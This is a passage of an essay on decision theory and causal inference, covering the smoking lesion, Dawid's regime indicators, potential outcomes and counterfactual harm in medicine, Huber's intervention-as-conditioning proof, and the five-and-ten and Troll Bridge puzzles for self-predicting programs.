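| Lesion | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| No lesion | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 210 | 500 | 90 |

So 42% of smokers get cancer and only 18% of non-smokers do. Take a woman who doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and who values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10. If she uses these percentages as her conditional probabilities, EDT tells her to abstain:

- smoking: 1 − 0.42 × 10 = −3.2
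- abstaining: −0.18 × 10 = −1.8

But abstaining would not protect her. Of the 1,000 people, 300 would get cancer whether somebody made them all smoke or stopped them all from smoking. With a risk of 0.3 either way, smoking is worth −2 and abstaining −3, so she should smoke.

### A variable for how the exposure arises

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describes causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which a person uses data about other people to help with a choice of their own. Write T for the exposure (1 for smoking, 0 for not smoking) and Y for the outcome. Dawid adds a regime indicator, F_T, which takes three values:

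- F_T = 1: an intervention sets T to 1
- F_T = 0: an intervention sets T to 0
- F_T = ∅: nobody intervenes, and T takes whatever value it naturally would

The data on smokers come from the regime ∅, but the woman wants to compare the regimes F_T = 1 and F_T = 0. She should therefore condition on F_T = 1, which gives a cancer risk of 0.3, and not on T = 1 in the regime ∅, which gives 0.42. Pearl writes the same quantity as P(Y | do(T = 1)). Dawid calls the distributions of Y under F_T = 1 and F_T = 0 "hypothetical", because each describes what she expects to happen on the hypothesis that she takes that act. She needs only these two distributions to work out her expected loss under each act and pick the act with the smaller loss.

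F_T has no probability of its own. The chooser sets it, so it works like a parameter that selects one of three distributions. P(Y | F_T = 1) is therefore not a ratio of two credences, and the woman can use it even if she is certain that she won't smoke.

Two assumptions can link the data to her choice. The first is that she resembles the people in the data in whatever matters to the outcome. The second, which statisticians call ignorability, is that once we know whether someone smokes, it makes no difference to their risk how that came about. Dawid writes this as

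Y ⊥ F_T | T

where "⊥" means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Randomly assigning the exposure usually justifies ignorability, but it fails for the lesion. Among those who smoke, the risk is 0.42 if they do so naturally and 0.3 if somebody makes them.

If researchers can measure the lesion, L, a weaker pair of conditions can take the place of ignorability:

- L ⊥ F_T: intervening on smoking does not change who has the lesion
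- Y ⊥ F_T | (T, L): given the lesion and the smoking, the risk is the same however the smoking arose

L is then a sufficient covariate, as Dawid (2020) calls it in *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, a set of lecture slides. The risk under an intervention is

P(Y | F_T = t) = Σ P(L | F_T = ∅) × P(Y | T = t, L, F_T = ∅)

Every term on the right comes from the observed population, and for either value of t the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. None of these conditions involves what would have happened to a particular smoker if they had abstained. Data from the regime ∅ cannot establish the conditions, but an experiment could refute them.

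### Is the woman's own choice an intervention?

Dawid assumes that the chooser is free to set T. An evidentialist may doubt this, since in the story the lesion influences people's decisions. If the woman's deliberation is just another way the lesion causes smoking, she is in the regime ∅, and 0.42 is the right figure for smoking.

A quantity in Dawid's slides partly answers the doubt. Suppose the woman notices a craving and realises that, left to herself, she would smoke. She wants to know how smoking and abstaining compare for people with that inclination. In the data, all the inclined people smoked, so their risk if they abstain is missing. Dawid shows that one can still get the difference from the overall rate, the rate in an experiment where nobody may smoke, and the share of people who naturally smoke:

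(P(Y | F_T = ∅) − P(Y | F_T = 0)) / P(T = 1 | F_T = ∅) = (0.3 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0

Her craving is bad news, since her risk is now 0.42, but the risk is the same whether or not she smokes, so she may as well smoke. Evidentialists often defend EDT with a similar argument, known as the tickle defence. She can feel the craving before she chooses, and once she conditions on it, the act is no further evidence of the lesion.

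This works because the lesion affects smoking only through something she can notice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have foreseen the agent's whole deliberation, including how the agent responds to any inclination it notices. A causal theorist will say that the agent sets its choice from outside and that the contents of the box don't depend on F_T. An evidentialist will say that an agent whose choice has been predicted is in the regime ∅. Dawid's notation can express both views but gives no reason to prefer either.

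### Two outcomes for every patient

Many statisticians describe treatment effects with *potential outcomes*. Each patient has two, Y(1) if treated and Y(0) if not. On this approach, both exist before anyone decides on a treatment, and the decision determines which one we see. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for field experiments, and Donald Rubin revived it in the 1970s. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the individual causal effect, which nobody can observe because a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient.

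A randomised trial shows the distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), but not their joint distribution. Dawid (2014) illustrates this in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* with aspirin and the logarithm of headache duration. If both potential outcomes have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the individual effects have variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². Changing ρ doesn't change the predicted results of any trial. But if ρ is 1, aspirin shortens everybody's headache by the same proportion, whereas if ρ is 0, the individual effects vary widely and some people's headaches may last longer with aspirin than without.

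Dawid calls conclusions that depend only on the two separate distributions "sheep", and those that depend on ρ "goats". He objects that someone with a fully specified model can calculate a goat without noticing that another model, which fits all possible data equally well, gives a different answer. Even a standard analysis can contain a goat. Neyman argued in 1935 that for certain experimental designs, the usual test of whether treatments differ is valid only if each treatment has the same effect on every unit. We could not check this condition with any data.

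A simple case with recovery rates shows how much a trial leaves open. Suppose that 0.6 of patients recover if treated and 0.5 if not. Call the share who recover only if treated b, for benefit, and the share who recover only if untreated h, for harm. The patients who recover either way belong to both recovery rates, so

b − h = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

Since h cannot be negative, b is at least 0.1. And b cannot exceed 0.5, because only half the patients fail to recover without treatment. So the share helped lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the share harmed between 0 and 0.4. Here are the two extremes for 100 patients:

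| | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 10 |
| Recover only if treated | 10 | 50 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 40 |
| Do not recover either way | 40 | 0 |
| **Recoveries if doctors treat all** | **60** | **60** |
| **Recoveries if doctors treat none** | **50** | **50** |

A doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible should treat everyone, and doesn't need to know which column is right or whether there is a fact about it. The same holds for any goal that depends only on how many patients recover under each policy.

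### When harm has its own weight

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl think doctors should care about which patients a treatment helps and which it harms. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call this approach "dangerously misguided". They consider a rule that a doctor should treat a patient only if the probability of helping them (b) is more than λ times the probability of harming them (h), where λ is how many times worse it is to harm a patient than to fail to help one.

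With λ = 2, the doctor should treat under the first column above, since 10 is more than twice 0, but not under the second, since 50 is less than twice 40. The advice changes where b is 0.2 and h is 0.1, and the trial can't show which side of that point the patients are on.

Mueller and Pearl answer that data from ordinary practice, where patients choose for themselves, can narrow the range. In one of their examples, a trial finds that 49% of men recover with a treatment and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 100 men who make their own choices fare like this:

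| | Recover | Do not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Choose treatment | 49 | 21 |
| Decline treatment | 21 | 9 |

The trial implies that 49 of the 100 men would recover if doctors treated them all. Men who choose treatment account for all 49 of those recoveries, so no man who declines it would recover if treated. Likewise, the 21 men who would recover if nobody were treated all decline treatment, so no man who chooses it would recover without it. The treatment therefore helps 49 men and harms 21.

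Dawid and Senn apply the rule with λ = 3. Since 49 is less than 3 × 21, the doctor withholds the treatment, and 21 men in 100 recover instead of 49. They find it hard to see how this could be ethical. (The weight of 3 is their own illustration. They model it on an argument in which Mueller and Pearl used 2, and with 2 the doctor would treat these men.)

The table also contains a better policy than either of these. If the doctor asks each man what he wants and does that, 70 recover. Dawid and Senn argue more generally that knowing the patient's preference would make the decision trivial in the special cases where Mueller and Pearl's method gives exact figures. Still, it took the combination of data that Mueller and Pearl recommend to reveal how much the men's preferences mattered, because the trial alone gave no sign of it. The decision-theoretic approach can also use this discovery by treating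 the preference as a covariate.

The method also assumes that the men in the trial and the men outside it are alike, even in what they would choose. Dawid and Senn think this is very unlikely in practice. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, where some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, but patients in the two groups of centres differed at the start, and outcomes differed between the groups even among patients who took lumiracoxib.

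Their ethical objection is less decisive. Fewer patients recover under the rule, but a doctor who thinks it is worse to kill a patient than to let one die may knowingly accept that. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) are more guarded in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*. They find that when the outcome is death, more people in general die under the policy that counts counterfactual harm, and they dispute that such policies naturally fit medical ethics and the law. But they say the choice of a utility function remains highly subjective. A doctor whose utility function gives weight to harm cares about something that regime variables cannot express, because a patient is harmed only if he would have recovered without the treatment.

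A loss can depend on what would have happened without having this consequence. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers losses that depend on all of a patient's potential outcomes. Under a strong form of ignorability, the data determine the expected loss if and only if the loss is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome.

Suppose a recovery is worth 1 and a doctor regrets, by an amount c, treating anyone who would have recovered anyway, whether or not they recover with treatment. Half the patients would recover untreated, so the expected regret from treating is 0.5c, and the doctor should treat if this is less than the gain of 0.1, that is, if c is below 0.2. The penalty for harm is not additive, since it applies only when a patient fails to recover with treatment and would have recovered without it. Someone who takes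 the device view can share the doctor's regret about unnecessary treatment and still get all the numbers from a trial, but they can't do this with a special aversion to harm.

### The dispute over Dawid's framework

Dawid and Senn think potential outcomes make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that will happen. Even then, they say, we have to act on the limited information we have, so it is pointless to imagine what we could do with more.

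Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, accepts that regime variables can handle interventions. He arranges causal questions on a ladder whose three rungs are observing, intervening and imagining what would have happened. Dawid's framework reaches the second rung, but Pearl objects that it excludes everything on the third, including personalised treatment and whether one event caused another in a particular case.

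Dawid conceded in 2014 that some form of counterfactual logic seems unavoidable for finding the cause of an effect that has already occurred, as a court must do to assign blame. In *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2024), he likewise says that potential outcomes are inessential on the second rung but "seem unavoidable" on the third. He and Pearl therefore agree that some questions are counterfactual, but disagree about whether a doctor has to ask them when choosing a treatment.

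Pearl also argues that the regime variable depends on causal knowledge that statistics cannot provide. Dawid's reply, published in 2022 under the same title as his original paper, uses two graphs to explain what they disagree about. A graph with an arrow from T to Y and one with an arrow from Y to T fit exactly the same observations. When we add F_T to each, they make different claims:

- F_T → T → Y: ignorability holds, so the observed relation between T and Y survives an intervention on T
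- F_T → T ← Y: intervening on T makes no difference to the distribution of Y

Pearl infers that we must know which way the arrow points before we add F_T. He thinks people store this knowledge as a picture of which variables "listen to" which others. He says that after 37 years with Dawid's independence notation, he still can't tell whether a list of independence statements is complete. Dawid answers that his graphs contain F_T from the beginning, so he never starts from a graph of observations alone. He also finds "listening" an obscure metaphor.

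Pearl is right that someone has to supply a causal judgement. But the judgement the two graphs require is about how outcomes are distributed when people intervene, and an experiment can provide evidence about that. The judgement does not require a fact about how one patient would have fared under the other treatment.

Ilya Shpitser (2022), in his comment on Dawid's paper, stays out of the debate over counterfactuals but questions the emphasis on decisions. He says researchers run many trials to establish a scientific relationship, and the results affect policy only indirectly, often as part of a large body of similar studies. He likes that Dawid defines interventions only for some variables, but points out that this can make effects harder to calculate, because standard derivations often assume that one could also set the variables between the treatment and the outcome. Shpitser derives two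 results without that assumption and says it is not obvious how to do so in general.

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, use potential outcomes but share some of Dawid's suspicion. Pearl's models usually assume that the unobserved influences on different variables are independent. Richardson and Robins call this assumption untestable and note that it lets one calculate causal quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could reveal. Their own "single-world" graphs each concern one intervention at a time, so they need no assumption about the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0). They show that a slightly reformulated version of Dawid's theory has the same structure as theirs.

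They do think Dawid needs a variable for intention to treat, meaning the treatment a person would take if nobody intervened. They argue that without it he cannot express ignorability or the effect of treatment on those who take it. Dawid replies that the statement Y ⊥ F_T | T already expresses ignorability, and that a covariate such as the lesion is enough to express the effect on the treated. One finds the effect of smoking separately for people with and without the lesion, then averages the two, weighting them by how common the lesion is among smokers. In the lesion case both effects are zero, so the effect on smokers is also zero.

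Richardson and Robins also describe clumsy interventions that disturb more than the treatment but happen to reproduce the observed relation between treatment and outcome. They call the apparent causal relation spurious, and complain that without the intention variable, Dawid's graph can't distinguish it from a genuine one. Dawid says that if those were the interventions available to him, the observed figures would be the right ones for his decision. This seems a fair answer for someone choosing an act, though it would not satisfy a scientist who wants to know how the treatment works.

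### Counterfactual probabilities without hidden facts

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise. Pearl turns a probabilistic model into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables that determine how each unit would respond to each treatment. Beckers agrees with Dawid that in some cases these variables correspond to nothing real, and gives examples where no realistic deterministic model exists. But he rejects Dawid's claim that counterfactuals are meaningless in those cases.

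His theory applies to causally complete models, meaning those in which no further cause would improve the prediction of an outcome. He argues that the potential outcomes in such a model must be independent of each other. If a complete model gave every patient a 0.6 chance of recovering with the treatment and a 0.5 chance without it, the share helped would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the share harmed 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A doctor with λ = 2 would then withhold the treatment. A patient who took it and did not recover would still have had a 0.5 chance of recovering without it, although nothing about him determines whether he would have.

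This suits the device view, because the doctor gets a number for harm from the chances alone. But Beckers admits that completeness may be very hard to establish in practice. His clearest examples are systems that people have built, such as computer programs. If a doctor had assumed completeness for Mueller and Pearl's men, she would have concluded from the trial that the treatment helps about 39 in 100 and harms about 11, instead of 49 and 21. The error arises because the trial figures leave out what the men wanted.

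### Huber's proof

Dawid conditions on a variable that has no probability. Franz Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, proves that interventions can also be a case of ordinary conditioning if the causal model is acyclic, meaning no chain of causes leads back to its start.

A simplified lesion case illustrates the proof. Half the population has the lesion. Everyone with it smokes and gets cancer, and nobody without it smokes or gets cancer. In the model's two equations, smoking and cancer each take the same value as the lesion. Huber calls each of the eight combinations of lesion, smoking and cancer a possible world, and only two of these worlds obey both equations.

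An intervention that stops everyone from smoking replaces the first equation with "nobody smokes" and leaves the second alone. This table lists the three worlds that matter:

| World | Original model | Conditional on not smoking | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smoking, cancer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No lesion, no smoking, no cancer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lesion, no smoking, cancer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

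The intervention moves the 0.5 from the first world to the third, where the lesion is still present but the person doesn't smoke. This is imaging, with the model used to define which non-smoking world is most similar to the first. Conditioning on not smoking can't produce the last column, because the third world starts with probability zero and conditioning can't raise a probability from zero.

Huber avoids this problem with a wider probability function that gives some probability to all eight worlds, including those that break the equations. Suppose each has probability 1/8. If we condition on both original equations, the first two worlds in the table remain, with probability 0.5 each. If we instead condition on "nobody smokes" and the cancer equation, the second and third remain, again with 0.5 each. So imaging the original probabilities gives the same result as conditioning the wider function.

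Huber's derivation relies on the wider function making the probability of having the lesion independent of which equations hold. If the function instead gave the third world three times the weight of the second, the same conditioning would put the risk of cancer after the intervention at 0.75.

The condition also requires more than that she does not smoke. It requires that what *would* be the case if an intervention stopped her from smoking *is* the case. Lewis's triviality proof doesn't apply, because it concerned conditioning on the antecedent alone and used the same probability function throughout.

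Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a form of EDT. In that version, the chooser conditions on her total evidence, which normally includes the fact that she brings the act about herself. One function now covers both the undisturbed system and the system after an intervention, which gives the replacement claim much of what Vassend said it lacked. For the device view, this means that a person can calculate causal advice from a list of combinations without supposing that the non-smoker with the lesion exists anywhere.

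However, the weights on worlds that break the equations are not the credences of someone who is certain of the model, and the model has to specify which equations survive the intervention. The proof assumes this specification and does not establish what makes a model correct. Huber notes that one existing way to represent an agent's uncertainty about the model makes the advice depend on how the states are divided, as the simple umbrella formula did. He sketches a more general kind of model to avoid this.

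An evidentialist can also accept the proof and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the agent conditions on having set its choice independently of what the predictor saw, the probability that the box is full stays at 0.5. If it conditions only on taking one box, the probability is 0.99. Given Huber's result, causal and evidential theorists can both condition, but they still have to settle which of these facts an agent learns when it chooses.

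## How can an agent weigh an act it will not take?

When an agent compares its acts, it can condition on A only if it gives A a probability above zero, because the ratio P(A and B) / P(A) is otherwise undefined. But people often consider acts to which they give probability zero. Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* describes Jack, who needs to go to town and can take the bus for £2 or a chauffeured limousine for £2,000. Jack is not rich, and we can suppose he is certain that he will take the bus. Asked why, he can say that the limousine would cost £1,998 more and take him to the same place. That is a good reason, but it concerns an act to which he gives probability zero.

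His probability of being £2,000 poorer, given that he hires the limousine, is 0/0, which is undefined. The material conditional in logic is an "if" that needs no probabilities. It is true unless its first part is true and its second part is false. But Jack will not hire the limousine, so every material conditional that begins "if I hire the limousine" is true, including the one that ends "I lose £2,000" and the one that ends "I win £1 million". A rule of doing whatever has the best true conditional would therefore require him to hire the limousine.

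Imaging can handle Jack's case, but it needs a similarity ordering of worlds. Anyone who hoped to replace talk of alternative worlds with conditional probabilities would prefer to avoid such an ordering.

### Conditional probability without the ratio

Jack could stop defining conditional probability as a ratio and treat it as a basic notion, an approach that the philosopher Alan Hájek has long defended. The usual formula then becomes a constraint:

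P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) determines P(B | A) when P(A) is positive. When P(A) is zero, the rule reduces to 0 = 0 × P(B | A), which is true whatever the value of P(B | A). So Jack can consistently give zero probability to hiring the limousine and still be almost certain that he will be £2,000 poorer, given that he hires it.

He could just as consistently be certain that he will be a millionaire, given that he hires the limousine. Bets would not expose the mistake, because every bet conditional on his hiring it will be void. In practice he gets the right number from the firm's price list. That is respectable on the device view, but he is relying on his knowledge of what limousines cost, since the rules of probability permit the number without determining it.

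### A small chance of every act

Perhaps Jack should admit that he isn't quite certain he won't hire the limousine. Suppose he gives hiring it a credence of 0.001. He would hire it only if something unusual had happened, so say that 0.0008 of this credence goes to worlds where he has become immensely rich and 0.0002 to worlds where a brain tumour has affected his judgement. The ratio now has a value, and the probability that he is rich, given that he hires the limousine, is 0.8. Hiring it is therefore excellent news, and EDT may well recommend it.

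If Jack checks his bank balance and rules out the fortune, all the remaining probability goes to the tumour. EDT then tells him to take the bus because hiring a limousine would be a sign of a tumour, which is the wrong reason. Schwarz observes that we instead reason forward from the act to its results, without asking what could have led Jack to do it, as if the act were an intervention without causes. Schwarz finds this puzzling because we know that choices have causes.

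Giving every act a small chance therefore ensures that the agent can calculate a value for each one, but the value of an improbable act depends on how it would come about. The agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged it faced the same problem.

### Does a deliberating agent predict itself?

Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view Jack should have no probability of zero for the limousine while he is still choosing. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions:

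- Weak thesis: an agent that is choosing gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1.
- Strong thesis: an agent that is choosing gives its options no probabilities at all.

Many people would reject one consequence of the weak thesis, but Levi accepts it. If Jack is certain that he won't hire the limousine, hiring it is not one of his options, even if he believes he has the power to do it. Jack can then no longer explain his choice by saying that the limousine was the worse option.

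The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn also defends, seems to leave EDT with no ratios for any act. Rabinowicz replies that an agent may have conditional probabilities without having all the unconditional ones, provided that it could fill the gaps consistently. The gaps spread, however. The student's probability of passing was 0.8 given that he studied and 0.4 given that he didn't. If he also has a credence of 0.6 in passing overall, these three numbers determine his credence in studying:

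P(study) = (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5

So if he has no credence about whether he'll study, he can't have one about whether he'll pass either. Spohn and Levi accept this result and extend the thesis to every event whose probability depends on what the agent does.

Their main arguments concern bets. Suppose Jack could also walk to town, which he values 4 units of utility less than taking the bus, and a bookmaker offers him bets that he will walk. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 nets him 5, so he should take it and walk. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 nets him only 2, so he should decline it and take the bus. Both bets cost two thirds of what they pay, so someone with a definite probability of walking should treat them alike. Spohn concludes that there is no such probability.

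Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes Jack is certain to walk once he has taken the first bet. Jack could be certain of that only if he were certain of his own rationality, and then he would often be certain what he was going to do, contrary to the weak thesis. Rabinowicz grants a more careful version of the argument, in which the offer of a bet changes how likely Jack is to walk. But he takes this to show that bets measure some beliefs poorly, not that Jack lacks those beliefs.

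Levi combines the bet and the act into a single choice. Suppose the bus is Jack's best option. Taking the bus while paying £1 for a bet that returns £1 if he takes it is then just as good, so he should accept the bet. This suggests that his probability of taking the bus is 1 and his probability of walking is 0. By the weak thesis, walking would then not be an option. The same would hold for every inferior act, leaving no options for a theory of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this conclusion by denying that Jack has probabilities for these acts.

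Rabinowicz answers that someone can be willing to do two things together but unwilling to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but will not want to accelerate if there is some doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, Jack may be happy to take the bus and bet on it, but wary of the bet by itself.

Spohn also argues that giving agents such probabilities is pointless, because they play no role in choosing. Rabinowicz thinks an agent can use them to identify options that deserve little attention. They also explain why some decisions are unstable, as in the puzzle "Death in Damascus", where a man believes that Death is waiting in whichever city Death has predicted he will choose. The more he inclines towards one city, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, and the better the other city looks.

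Hájek goes further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), arguing that if the strong thesis were true, gaps in a person's credences would be completely ordinary, because one would open every time the person deliberated rationally. He says such gaps would threaten the ratio formula and the usual account of learning by conditioning, among other things, but he thinks the thesis is false and so poses no threat to them.

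Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, allows deliberating agents considerable freedom in what they believe about their own acts. An agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her act, so she can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations between acts and states. In earlier work he argued that such beliefs are essential to her freedom but play no part in justifying what she does. Causal theorists can therefore let Jack be certain that he will take the bus and still evaluate hiring the limousine, since their formula does not use his probability of hiring it.

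Levi was not persuaded, and replied to Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Liu and Price defend a version of his slogan, but they think the dispute partly depends on what "credence" and "deliberation" mean. If someone asks Jack whether he believes he will take the bus, he normally answers by considering whether to take it. In that respect, his belief differs from a forecast of someone else's behaviour.

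The belief can still be wrong. The forum post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* considers a person who believes they will go to the beach this evening. A tsunami may close the beach, or the person may catch a cold or not feel like going when the time comes. The post concludes that such beliefs turn out true or false like any others. This seems right about plans for the evening, but it is less clear for an act the agent is choosing now, which is the only case Levi was concerned with.

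Even the strong thesis helps only while Jack is deliberating. Once he is on the bus, he is certain that he did not hire the limousine, yet he can still explain why hiring it would have been a waste of money.

### A move that nobody makes

In game theory, an act with probability zero can decide what everyone else does. Ann and Bob play a game in which each move either stops the game or lets it continue:

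| Move | If the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's opening move | Ann gets 2, Bob gets 2 | Bob moves |
| Bob's move | Ann gets 1, Bob gets 1 | Ann moves again |
| Ann's final move | Ann gets 0, Bob gets 0 | Ann gets 3, Bob gets 3 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At her final move Ann would continue, since 3 is more than 0. Bob can foresee this, so he would also continue, getting 3 instead of 1. Ann can foresee that too, so she continues at the start and they both get 3.

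There is another equilibrium, meaning a set of plans in which neither player could do better by changing only their own plan. Ann stops at once because she expects Bob to stop if she continues, and they both get 2. Bob does plan to stop. He is certain that Ann will not continue, but if she did, he would think she was prone to blunders and might blunder again. Let r be his probability that Ann would continue at her final move, given that she continues at her first. For Bob, continuing is worth 3r and stopping is worth 1, so he should stop if r is less than 1/3.

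The result depends on r, which the ratio can't determine because Bob gives probability zero to Ann's continuing. All his credences about what will actually happen in the game are compatible with any value of r from 0 to 1.

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that players follow backward induction in games of this kind if it is common knowledge that they are rational. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) By "rational" he meant rational at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. On that definition, Bob relies on Ann to choose rationally at her final move, no matter how he came to be asked, so r is 1.

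Robert Stalnaker argued that common knowledge of rationality, in a more ordinary sense, does not have this consequence. Whether Bob's plan is rational depends on what he *would* believe if Ann surprised him. He may know that Ann is rational and still be disposed to give up that belief if she makes a move he was certain she wouldn't make. In the equilibrium where Ann stops, neither player does anything irrational, and both can know this.

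The disagreement is over which claims about unreached points to build into the assumption of rationality, not over Aumann's theorem. Someone who holds the device view can treat r as part of Bob's model of Ann, but both players lose a unit of utility if Bob sets r too low.

Giving every move a small chance of being played does not determine r either. If Ann continues at the start because her hand slipped, and slips are rare and independent, r is close to 1. If she continues because she has misread the payoffs, r may be much lower.

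The thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction also has consequences for games. A player who knows that everyone is rational knows that they are rational themselves, and can often work out what they are about to do, which the thesis rules out. Rabinowicz suggests assuming only that each player believes the *others* are rational, believes that the others believe the same about the players other than themselves, and so on. Ann must also predict her own final move when she makes her first one, but Levi allows agents to predict choices they have yet to face.

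### The program that takes five dollars

A computer program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that a deterministic program will choose exactly one act, so a world where the same code chooses another is logically impossible. Claims about logically impossible worlds are called "counterpossibles" in the paper and "logical counterfactuals" elsewhere. Some of them seem sensible. For example, we can ask how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, a mathematical claim that, if true, would make many hard problems easy to solve. The answer would seem just as sensible after someone proved that P does not equal NP.

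The five-and-ten problem illustrates the danger. A program can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof of what it gets if it takes each one, and then takes whichever note has the larger amount in the first such proof it finds. Consider this sentence, S:

"If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0."

1. Suppose S is the first such sentence that the program proves. Its code then makes it take the five.
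2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well, because a material conditional with a false first part is true.
4. By examining its own code, the program can therefore prove that if S has a proof of this kind, S is true.
5. Löb's theorem says that if a system of ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S.

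So S has a proof, and a program that finds it before any other proof will take the five. Everything the program has proved is true. It didn't take the ten, so it is true that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. But this is as useless for advice as the truths about Jack and the limousine.

The order of the search can prevent this. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the program will not take some act. Arithmetic could then prove that the act leads to the best outcome, because a conditional of this kind is true whenever its "if" part is false. The program would either take that act, contradicting the proof, or take another act that it had proved leads to the best outcome. So if arithmetic is consistent, either the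 program gets the best outcome or there is no act that it provably won't take, and the conditionals it finds are genuine.

This protects the program only when it evaluates its own acts. Suppose it studies a simpler program that always chooses Low, when High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. If it considers Medium before High, it can prove that the other program does not choose Medium, and therefore that choosing Medium leads to 3. It then reports that Medium is the best choice. The paper describes this result as troubling and expresses doubt that a satisfactory general method for counterpossibles exists. It adds that replacing proofs with expected utilities would bring back the zero-probability problem, because an act that the program does not choose would have probability zero.

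Other designs use a "chicken rule": if the program proves it will not do an act, it must do that act at once. If its logic is consistent, it can then never prove which acts it will avoid. The rule in effect enforces Levi's weak thesis on the program. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a related thesis, that if an agent is free to choose, its act cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it uses no randomness. A program with the chicken rule is an extreme case of this, at least for its own predictions.

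### Troll Bridge

The puzzle that led Demski to keep counterfactual and conditional expectations separate concerns programs of this sort. *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0.

In the simplest version the agent acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and those axioms are inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing has a payoff at least as good as staying. It can reason like this:

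1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose I cross.
2. Since I crossed, I must also have proved that crossing leads to 10, or at any rate to 0.
3. Arithmetic can check what my code does, so it also proves that I cross. It therefore proves that my payoff is −10 and that my payoff is something else, which makes it inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
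5. Therefore, if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

The agent stays off the bridge. We all believe that arithmetic is consistent, so we believe that the bridge is safe.

This agent understandably stays off the bridge, since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong. It reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, much as Jack avoids the limousine because only a man with a brain tumour would hire one. The post compares the puzzle to the smoking lesion.

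A version with probabilities shows why ruling out self-prediction does not help. The agent follows EDT, is certain of whatever it can prove, and has a chicken rule that makes it cross if it assigns zero probability to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of that rule.

Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, and that it crosses. Its expected utility for crossing was −10, which is worse than the 0 for not crossing, so only the chicken rule can have made it cross. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. As before, it follows by Löb's theorem that the agent can prove this, so it never crosses.

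An agent that thought a safe crossing was 99% likely would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The agent in the puzzle never does this calculation, because it is certain of the explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit.

The chicken rule was meant to block spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem, but here it supplies the bad reason that the troll punishes. Without the rule, the spurious proofs come back. Occasionally crossing at random to gather experience is no better, because the troll can treat randomness as a bad reason too. According to the post, one kind of learning agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

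One reader thought the agent was reasoning sanely. If it can cross only by proving that its logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove that, it should not cross. The post's author replied with an analogy to chess. A player who asks what would happen after a move should not begin by assuming that only a madman would make it, because then the move would look bad merely because the player was going to reject it. That reply is convincing about chess, where the opponent responds only to the move. The troll also responds to the agent's reasons for crossing, so evidence about those reasons is relevant, although it hardly justifies certainty.

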